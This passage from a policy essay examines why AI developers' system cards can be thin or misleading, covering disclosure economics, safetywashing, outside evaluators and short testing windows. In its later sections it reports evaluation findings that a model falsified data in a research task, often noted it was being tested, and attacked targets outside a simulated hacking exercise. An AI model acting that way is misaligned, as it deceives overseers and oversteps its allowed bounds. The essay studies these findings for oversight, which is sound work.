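Some companies may have concluded that disclosure hurts them more than it helps. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that some developers publish partial model cards and others release only enough information to stay competitive. They think this is short-sighted, because secrecy makes customers more cautious and attracts regulators. They also argue that the basic design of these models is no longer much of a secret, so a company's advantage now depends on how well it refines and applies them and whether customers trust it. They work for Red Hat, which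 sells open-source software, so one would expect them to be optimistic about openness.

### What a plaintiff or a journalist can quote

Fear of lawsuits better explains why developers leave out safety findings in particular. Company lawyers often warn staff not to write down anything that a plaintiff could later quote. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes encourages self-harm. The developer reduces the problem without eliminating it, describes what remains in the system card and launches the model. If a user later comes to harm, the family's lawyer can use the card to argue that the company knew about the problem. The lawyer would have less evidence against a rival that never wrote it up.

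Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that readers may take a documented risk as a sign of negligence or unreliability. Legal advice is normally confidential, so it is hard to know how often it changes a card. Fear of legal consequences could also affect what companies publish even if courts rarely punish candour.

Bad publicity is easier to observe. Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fortune reported the warning the same day under the headline *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A rival that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to publish a list of risks for journalists to quote.

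Anthropic had a good reason to include the warning, since securities law lets investors sue a company that hides an important risk from them. Companies therefore have a legal reason to disclose risks, even though fear of injury claims gives them a reason to keep quiet. But a duty to mention a risk doesn't ensure a full discussion of it, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting Anthropic as much like a normal company as possible.

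### Unravelling with a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added a proprietary cost to the theory of unravelling. His result can be shown with the same developers, whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers still pay a price equal to the score they expect and correctly work out what silence implies, but each developer that publishes now loses an amount *c* to rivals or litigants.

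Suppose publishing costs *c* = 10. If nobody publishes, buyers pay 50 for every model, so developers with scores above 60 gain by publishing. The developers who stay silent then have scores between 0 and 60, and buyers pay them only 30, so those with scores above 40 also gain by publishing. The cut-off then falls to 30, 25 and 22.5, and continues towards a limit of 20.

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way. If its score is *t*, it keeps *t* − *c* by publishing, and it receives the average score of the silent developers, *t*/2, by saying nothing:

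*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

At a cost of 10, the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of developers stay silent, and at a cost of 30, the lowest-scoring 60 per cent. At a cost of 50, nobody gains by publishing. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general condition for nobody publishing, which is that the cost is at least as large as the gap between the best possible score and the average.

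So silence can be rational for a developer with nothing terrible to hide. When the cost is 30, a developer with a score of 55 has a better model than average, but it would keep only 25 by publishing and gets 30 by staying silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or has good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost. They should still lower their estimate, in this case from 50 to 30. Customers in this example already do so, so teaching them to be more suspicious of silence won't help.

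The model may also explain why some cards are late. Zhu points out that a proprietary cost can shrink over time, which lowers the cut-off. Suppose publishing costs 30 on launch day, when rivals are keenest to learn about the new AI system, and 10 a month later. If developers and buyers repeat the calculation at each date, developers with scores between 20 and 60 will publish a month late. A legal cost probably wouldn't shrink, since a plaintiff can quote a late card as easily as one published on time. Fear of rivals is therefore a better explanation for late cards than fear of lawsuits, which better explains permanent omissions. A shortage of staff could also delay a card, so lateness alone doesn't show that competition caused it.

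### A policy of saying nothing

A developer that doesn't yet know its score might prefer to rule out publishing. If publishing costs 10, the fifth of developers that stay silent receive 10 each and the rest keep an average of 50 after paying the cost, so the overall average is 42. If a developer could commit to silence before running any tests, buyers would have no reason to infer anything about its score from the silence and would pay 50. Publishing moves money from developers with bad scores to those with good ones, but it doesn't raise the average payment, and the developers that publish still bear the cost.

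Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, found a similar conflict when one of two competing firms knows how strong demand for their product will be. If it reveals that demand is high, its rival produces more and drives down the price. The informed firm still discloses everything once it has the news, because it wants to raise its current market value, but it would have done better to commit to silence beforehand.

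These calculations leave out what the public gains. Smith notes that a cost to the firm isn't necessarily a loss to society, since others may benefit from what they learn. The calculations also treat a model's safety as fixed, but a developer that has to publish its results may work harder to improve them.

The assumption that every developer faces the same cost is questionable as well. If the main cost is legal, a bad finding should be more expensive to publish than a good one. If publishing is free for developers with scores above 50 and costs 30 for everyone else, the better developers all publish, the worse ones all stay silent, and a missing card reliably indicates a below-average model. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad model when developers fear rivals than when they fear lawsuits. Verrecchia warned that results in this field depend heavily on the details of each economic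 model.

### Why two developers might both stay silent

Two developers can both publish nothing even if each would prefer that both published. Suppose each earns 5 when neither publishes. Each thorough card makes customers trust the whole industry more, which is worth 3 to each company, but costs its publisher 4. The table shows what A and B earn, with A's amount first.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
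|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **A stays silent** | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B publishes, A earns 8 by staying silent and 7 by publishing. If B stays silent, A earns 5 by staying silent and 4 by publishing. A is therefore better off silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 7 each if both had published.

If a law fines a silent developer 2, a developer whose rival publishes now earns 6 by staying silent and still earns 7 by publishing. If the rival stays silent, the developer earns 3 by staying silent and 4 by publishing. Both companies therefore publish, and neither pays the fine. Customers could achieve the same result without a law by paying 2 less for an undocumented model, which is roughly what the optimistic view expects them to do.

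Whether developers want such a law depends on the proprietary cost. If it is below 3, each company gains by publishing even when its rival doesn't, so the law is unnecessary. Between 3 and 6, neither will publish voluntarily, but both gain if a law makes them do so. Above 6, the law leaves both worse off, so they would probably lobby against it.

This gives a developer a self-interested reason to ask for rules that bind it. For example, Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 before it became law. A company that already publishes long safety documents has little to lose from such a law, because it already bears most of the burden and its rivals would have to start publishing too.

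### The burden on small developers

Opponents of broad disclosure duties argue that the cost would hurt small companies most. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, makes this case for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. Disclosure laws often penalise mistakes and omissions, sometimes with criminal penalties, so a company has to spend money checking its report for them. A startup may not have a single lawyer to do this, while a large company may have thousands. If US states adopt different rules, the startup will have to follow each of them. Perault expects this to leave fewer competitors in the market in the long term.

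The arithmetic partly supports him. If a report costs $500,000 to prepare, that is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a year and 0.005% for one that takes in $10 billion. In the table's units, a large developer might face a cost of 4 and a startup a cost of 7. A rule that applied to both would then raise the large developer's earnings from 5 to 7 and reduce the startup's from 5 to 4. A large developer may want more openness, but its support for a disclosure law is weak evidence of this when the law would also hold back its smaller rivals.

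Perault's objection is more persuasive against proposals that would cover every developer than against SB 53, which applies only to frontier models and reserves its heavier duties for large companies. A startup that can afford to train a frontier model can probably also afford legal advice.

Perault also makes a constitutional argument that doesn't depend on a company's size. US courts are most willing to let governments require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. He thinks a duty to predict future safety risks would not meet this standard, because it would force a company to express an opinion. A duty to report completed tests seems easier to defend, though developers could still disagree about what the results mean.

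Perault would instead require a short fact sheet for each new base model, one that other companies may build on. It could list the release date, the training data cutoff, the supported languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to the terms of service and perhaps some standard benchmark scores. A startup could probably produce this in a day, and almost none of it would help a rival or a plaintiff, but it would tell customers very little about the model's dangers. Perault would leave further disclosure to voluntary competition between developers, and cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example that others might imitate. That could work if a developer gains enough by publishing thorough documentation when others don't, but in the two-company example such a developer would lose out to a rival that disclosed nothing.

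## The view that developers cannot be relied on to report on themselves

Sceptics doubt that more staff would be enough to fix a rushed card, or that more attentive customers or fewer drawbacks to disclosure would be enough to fix a thin one. A developer loses sales if it finds its model too dangerous to release, so the people who assess the danger work for a company that profits from a reassuring answer. Another month might improve their tests, but it would also give them time to write a more persuasive case for launching.

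A developer's reports on its own models can be misleading even if nobody lies. Staff who have spent a year on a model will tend to want it to be safe, and will probably look harder for mistakes in an alarming result than in a comforting one. If a developer ever builds a model that causes a catastrophe, most of its employees may have sincerely believed, on weak evidence, that it wouldn't.

### Why system cards may get worse

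Some sceptics expect system cards to deteriorate as models improve, mainly because the real risk will probably rise. A developer can honestly call the risk low while it is low, but later it would have to stretch the evidence to say the same. Governments are also growing more worried, and a candid statement that a model was very dangerous could lead a government to halt the company's work. Foreign governments, the public and the company's own employees might react strongly too, so the developer has several audiences to keep calm.

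Developers will also feel they have more to lose by slowing down if they believe they are close to a decisive lead. AI is speeding up research, so companies have more discoveries to protect, and more of the argument for a model's safety will depend on information that outsiders can't see. Critics may also have less time to find a card's flaws before the danger it describes arrives.

There is already some evidence that secrecy is growing. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

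It is less clear that developers will deny a rising risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026, the opposite of what the sceptics would predict. But the new rating was still only "low", and publishing it didn't require the company to withdraw a model. Developers will face a harder test when an honest assessment would stop a launch.

The sceptics accept that some things could improve system cards, but they expect developers' incentive to mislead to matter more. AI models can repeat an experiment many times, vary one part of it at a time, and read far more records of a model's behaviour than human testers could. Developers may put more effort into cards as more comes to depend on them, and governments and rivals will have more reason to read them closely.

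AI help could also make cards worse before it makes them better. Staff won't rely on analysis that is plainly bad, but they may rely on analysis that looks sound and isn't. Anthropic has reported signs of both effects. Its model made fair criticisms of the August risk report, and the company has warned about hurried teams accepting code they don't fully understand.

### Safetywashing and selective reporting

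Safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means using safety work to make a company or its products look safer than they are. One method is selective reporting, in which every published result is true but the selection misleads. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that even technically rigorous tests can mislead when companies report them selectively. A developer can also mislead by giving most of a model's card to its abilities, or by treating an inconclusive threshold test as good news.

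Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer published with what it knew, but Anthropic's August report allows a partial comparison. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version given to METR, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

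Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. However, the public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had trouble reaching the second conclusion.

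A long card can also contain plenty of data that doesn't support its conclusions. The blogger nostalgebraist made this complaint about a 120-page card from Anthropic. The best defence nostalgebraist could find was that the company might have had other reasons for its conclusions that it hadn't mentioned anywhere.

Vague warnings are more common outside the leading companies. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters had some safety content. But the safety sections often gave a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or failures. Such a disclaimer takes no effort to write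 and makes the developer look responsible. The amount of safety content varied with the developer and had almost no relation to a model's popularity, so users don't seem to have demanded it. Many of these models are far from the frontier, though, and frontier developers face more scrutiny.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Outside testers, the obvious alternative to self-reporting, depend on the developer too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence led to limited access, short testing windows and expensive tests. Axios reported that several testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits.

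An evaluator knows that if it complains about its access or publishes an unusually harsh report, the company could invite somebody else next time. It may therefore soften its judgements even if the company never threatens it or asks it to.

An evaluator's name in a system card can contribute to safetywashing. Readers may assume that METR approved a launch when it had only a few days with one checkpoint. They need to know what access the evaluator had and who chose and paid it. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 gave such details, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored 0 on selection and payment. Readers therefore had little means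 of ruling out bias, though the scores don't show that any evaluator was biased.

Voluntary access can work better than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the report. This is good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a serious outside assessment, at least while its conclusions don't threaten their plans.

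### The penalty on candour

Critics and plaintiffs can quote only what a developer publishes. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological weapons filters, which led to a headline about 133 million contractor chats. A rival with the same gap could have avoided such a headline by not disclosing the gap.

Developers that give outsiders access face the same penalty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the findings alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation. The concern was legitimate, but a company speeding up just as much in secret would not have prompted it.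 If critics mostly punish the developers that disclose, the others will learn to stay silent. This would be especially dangerous if the most secretive developer also became the most capable.

Some sceptics who want more scrutiny of system cards answer that critics should press silent rivals on the same point. Someone criticising Anthropic's filter failure, for example, could also ask OpenAI and Google whether their filters cover the contractors who rate their models. The critic would still explain why Anthropic's account was unsatisfactory, but would add that the others had given none. Critics could also praise the good parts of a weak card, and be easier on a developer that admits its card was rushed than on one that denies it.

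This takes little effort, and it makes missing information easier to notice, which unravelling requires. A rival asked a direct question has to answer, refuse, or admit that it hasn't checked. But refusing does little harm to a company whose customers don't choose it for its safety record. Critics will also find it easier to write about a known failure than an unanswered question, so they would have to keep asking for some time.

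### Whether admissions show honesty

Defenders of self-reporting can point to passages in system cards and risk reports that reflect badly on the developer. They can argue that a company that cared only about sales would surely have left out that its filter had failed or that a model had helped to debug its own tests.

This reply has some force, though less than it first seems to. Suppose an honest developer would publish an embarrassing finding 80% of the time, and a manipulative one 40% of the time, because small confessions make the rest of a document more believable. A reader who started at even odds should, after seeing the finding published, think the developer is honest with two-thirds probability. If the finding was about to leak anyway, both kinds of developer would publish it and the reader would learn nothing about the developer's honesty. An admission is the strongest evidence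 of honesty when it is damaging to the developer and outsiders were unlikely to discover the problem. The filter failure fits that description fairly well.

Admissions are also better evidence of a company's intentions than of its judgement. Staff can disclose every problem they know of and still be wrong about how serious they are. Someone without a stake in the launch needs to look at the same evidence to check their assessment.

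### Assessors who work inside the company

One remedy is to place outside assessors in the company with standing access to its models, records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the final checkpoint is not enough. Like Greenblatt, Apollo worries about internal use before launch, and it adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to give outsiders access. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

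Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

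The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements. Its sources are Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which quotes Anthropic's announcement; Apollo Research (2026), *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*; Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*; and Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

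| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **What the developer may have removed** | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
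| **What the assessor may reveal about this** | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. OpenAI can request delays as well as redactions, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

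OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which are the least likely to have a system card, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

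Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. METR will set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire, however, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work.

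METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how much an outside review can depend on its terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a broader right than the one it described in October. This may be because METR had started work in August. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust. They are better off trusting METR than Anthropic, because METR doesn't sell the model and took no payment for the work. But this assumes METR is independent and has enough staff.

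In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) disputes both assumptions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR has publicly disagreed over the early warning threshold, which suggests these ties don't prevent criticism, though it has yet to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a model. The worry about staffing is harder to answer, because Bot Mutiny reported that the eleven-week assessment had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews.

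SE Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, so embedding doesn't remove the dependence that Chan described. Transluce is in a similar position with OpenAI. The two plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. However, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI, even though Transluce couldn't overrule it.

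## How much does shortened testing time explain?

A developer that tests less before a launch has less to report, so shorter testing windows could make system cards thin even if everyone acts in good faith. The windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed are often very short, but they haven't shrunk steadily as releases have sped up, and two testers can get very different amounts of time with the same company's models.

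### How long outside testers get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing windows that developers and evaluators had made public for launches up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its results. The GPT-4 figure below comes from a Financial Times report, as summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

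| Model | Launch | Tester | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | All testers | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About two and a half months (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
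| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
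| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. No testing window in the table after GPT-4o's clearly reaches that. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before the launch, but the evaluation took three weeks. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time. The Code dates from July 2025, so launches before then could not have followed it.

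The table probably exaggerates how far testing time has fallen. The six-month figure for GPT-4 covers the whole testing effort, whereas most of the later figures cover one organisation's work. miclchen found only that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the GPT-4 launch, not how long those experts had the model. Many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length, which could have been longer or shorter than the periods in the table.

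Evaluators also can't use all of their time with a model for testing. An evaluator who receives a model a week before launch may spend the first day or two setting up, and has to finish early enough for the developer to read the results. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before the launch. Sometimes the most important test never happens. OpenAI said the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks (a jailbreak is a trick for getting past safeguards). But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the UK institute had been unable to verify this on the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own claim.

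Stating the length of a window takes one sentence, so a developer that leaves it out can't reasonably blame a lack of time.

### What OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new model o3. People involved in the work said that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that the company wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and said "they're all in a rush".

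The most specific complaint concerned fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen set of examples. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Decoder reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on a biological task, but none for any newer model. In this case, less testing did produce a thinner document. Lack of time may not have been the only reason for the missing tests, since they also require paying for custom data and outside experts.

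OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also defended testing checkpoints instead of the final models, saying the two were nearly identical. A former technical employee considered testing checkpoints bad practice.

The efficiency argument has some merit. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. One chip would need almost 23 years to do that work, but 10,000 chips could do it in less than a day. A company with that much hardware can do far more testing in a week than it could have done in 2023. Outside testers usually can't, because they depend on the limited access the developer gives them.

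The Financial Times account seems to conflict with METR's statement that it had three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini. Both could be accurate if OpenAI gave some testers much longer than others. Testers may also be more likely to speak anonymously to a newspaper if they are unhappy with the time they had.

### What testers can do in a few days

By July 2026 testers were making similar complaints about the industry in general. Some told Axios they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks.

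The card for Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of short testing time leaving a gap in a document. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Readers therefore lacked an outside opinion from Apollo on a model whose developer admitted, in the same card, to working under time pressure.

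Apollo assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, but having only three days limited what it could conclude. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo didn't consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, both because the testing window was so short and because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest.

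Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of that task, including the controls, so it had enough data. It probably needed more time to interpret it and to design tests that Astra was less likely to recognise. More computing power would help less with this kind of work, and even extra time might not be enough if models keep getting better at recognising tests.

The UK institute ran out of time to explain one of its results. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra had often suspected that the exercise was simulated, and when OpenAI published the card on launch day, the institute was still running experiments to find out how much this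 suspicion affected the model's behaviour. If OpenAI had waited for those results, readers would have known whether to be alarmed by the 60 cases.

Some tests now take so long that a few days is barely enough for one attempt. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser with almost no human help. The model took 29 hours to find a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Those 41 hours don't include checking the result. Longer tests will become more important as models work independently for longer, so a testing period that was adequate in 2024 may be too short for a newer model even if nobody shortens it.

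A longer window doesn't guarantee a fuller assessment. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 but ran only a small number of its own tests, using three tasks. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access and information reduce the rigour of outside tests, as short windows do. It notes that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A developer could therefore allow the full 20 business days and still give evaluators too little access or information for a rigorous assessment.

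A lack of money can also limit testing, and more time with the model wouldn't fix that. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal thought that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

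### Faster releases have not always meant shorter windows

Releases have become more frequent. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automated analysis of a privately run tracker, counts 21 releases from ten major developers in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and another 55 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 94 a year. The tracker may have missed some releases or counted minor ones, but such errors seem unlikely to account for a fourfold increase in two years.

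The top-ranked model has also been replaced more often. At the end of 2024, a new model took first place on one combined benchmark index about every 147 days, averaged over the latest five leaders. A year later the average had fallen to 16 days, though it had risen to 28 by July 2026. A developer that expects to lead for only a few weeks has a strong reason not to wait four weeks for testers.

Even so, 84 releases by ten developers average about one every six weeks per developer. Most of them could give testers four weeks with each model without releasing fewer models a year, because work on the next one can continue during the tests. The main drawback is that every model would reach customers later. A company might reasonably reject that delay, but doing so is a choice about when to sell a finished model and doesn't follow automatically from how many models the company makes.

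METR's testing windows grew from about a week in February 2025 to three weeks in August. METR then had two weeks in November, and two weeks again with Mythos 5.1 the following September. If the pace of releases were the main reason for short windows, they should have shrunk during 2025. The windows were for different models from two developers, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady reduction in testing time.

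By contrast, the UK institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, and had eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations.

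A tight schedule can't easily explain that decision, since METR had the same model for two weeks. ITPro mentions fears that American developers are becoming "protectionist", and notes the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's previous models in June. Whatever the motive, the decision was probably about who should see the model, though a reader who saw only the UK institute's shrinking testing windows might have attributed it to a lack of time.

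### Whether the fastest developers publish the thinnest cards

If a fast release pace were the main cause of poor documentation, the developers that release models most often should publish their cards the latest and with the least detail.

Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the idea that rapid releases lead to thin documentation. It launched major models at least five times between 28 May and 1 September 2026, an average of one every 24 days. The 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came less than two weeks after the one for Opus 4.8.

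The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212 pages and came out on 1 September, the day those models launched, more than five weeks after the previous launch. The longer of the two cards therefore followed the shorter gap, the opposite of what we would expect if less time led to thinner documentation. But the gap is only a rough guide to how long staff had to write, because they can work on several cards at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may also have needed more explanation than an update to them.

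OpenAI's record supports the time explanation slightly more. OpenAI made 63 of the 223 releases since 2018 in Keenable's analysis and Anthropic made 27, although OpenAI started several years earlier. But OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, 3 September. The card is a web page without page numbers and has about 248,000 characters, including appendices that OpenAI added later. Anthropic's card from two days earlier has about 392,000. With as many characters per page as Anthropic's, OpenAI's card would fill about 134 pages, so it is shorter but not thin.

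OpenAI saves time by extending old documents. It launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra, and described them in an appendix to Astra's card. The appendix gives their test results, but the main text explains most of the tests and the GPT-5.6 card describes the safeguards. This is inconvenient for readers but a sensible way to document closely related models. A developer too busy to write a new card could at least add an appendix to an old one.

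OpenAI also had to revise the Astra card after publication. Six days after the launch, it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that observing no failures didn't show the model was reliable. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly. A less hurried team might have caught both problems before launch. Still, OpenAI published a substantial card on time and then improved it, which is much better for readers than waiting weeks for a perfect one.

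Google fits the prediction poorly. It has 26 releases in the same analysis, almost the same number as Anthropic, but its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model. Meta and xAI are probably among the five developers that share the remaining 54 releases, an average of about 11 each. They would then release models less often than Anthropic, yet critics found Meta's safety report for Llama 4 too short, and xAI reportedly had no safety department. The Google and Meta examples are more than a year old, and both companies may have improved since. But they suggest that a slower schedule doesn't lead to good documentation unless the company also wants to produce it.

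Page counts are a crude measure of safety documentation. Charts and wide margins add pages without adding findings, and a company can copy standard passages from one card to the next. The last few pages of Anthropic's September card include a long list of websites that the model couldn't visit during one benchmark, which helps anyone trying to repeat the test but contains no information about danger. The single sentence about Apollo's three days in OpenAI's card is more useful than many full pages. Page counts also don't show which tests a developer never ran, so a hurried company could publish a very long card without the most important result.

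Five companies are too few to separate the effect of release pace from differences in money, staff and attitude. Anthropic has kept a fast release schedule and published thorough cards, which counts against the idea that a fast schedule makes thorough cards impossible. Its cards might still have been better with more time.

### When OpenAI moved its launch dates

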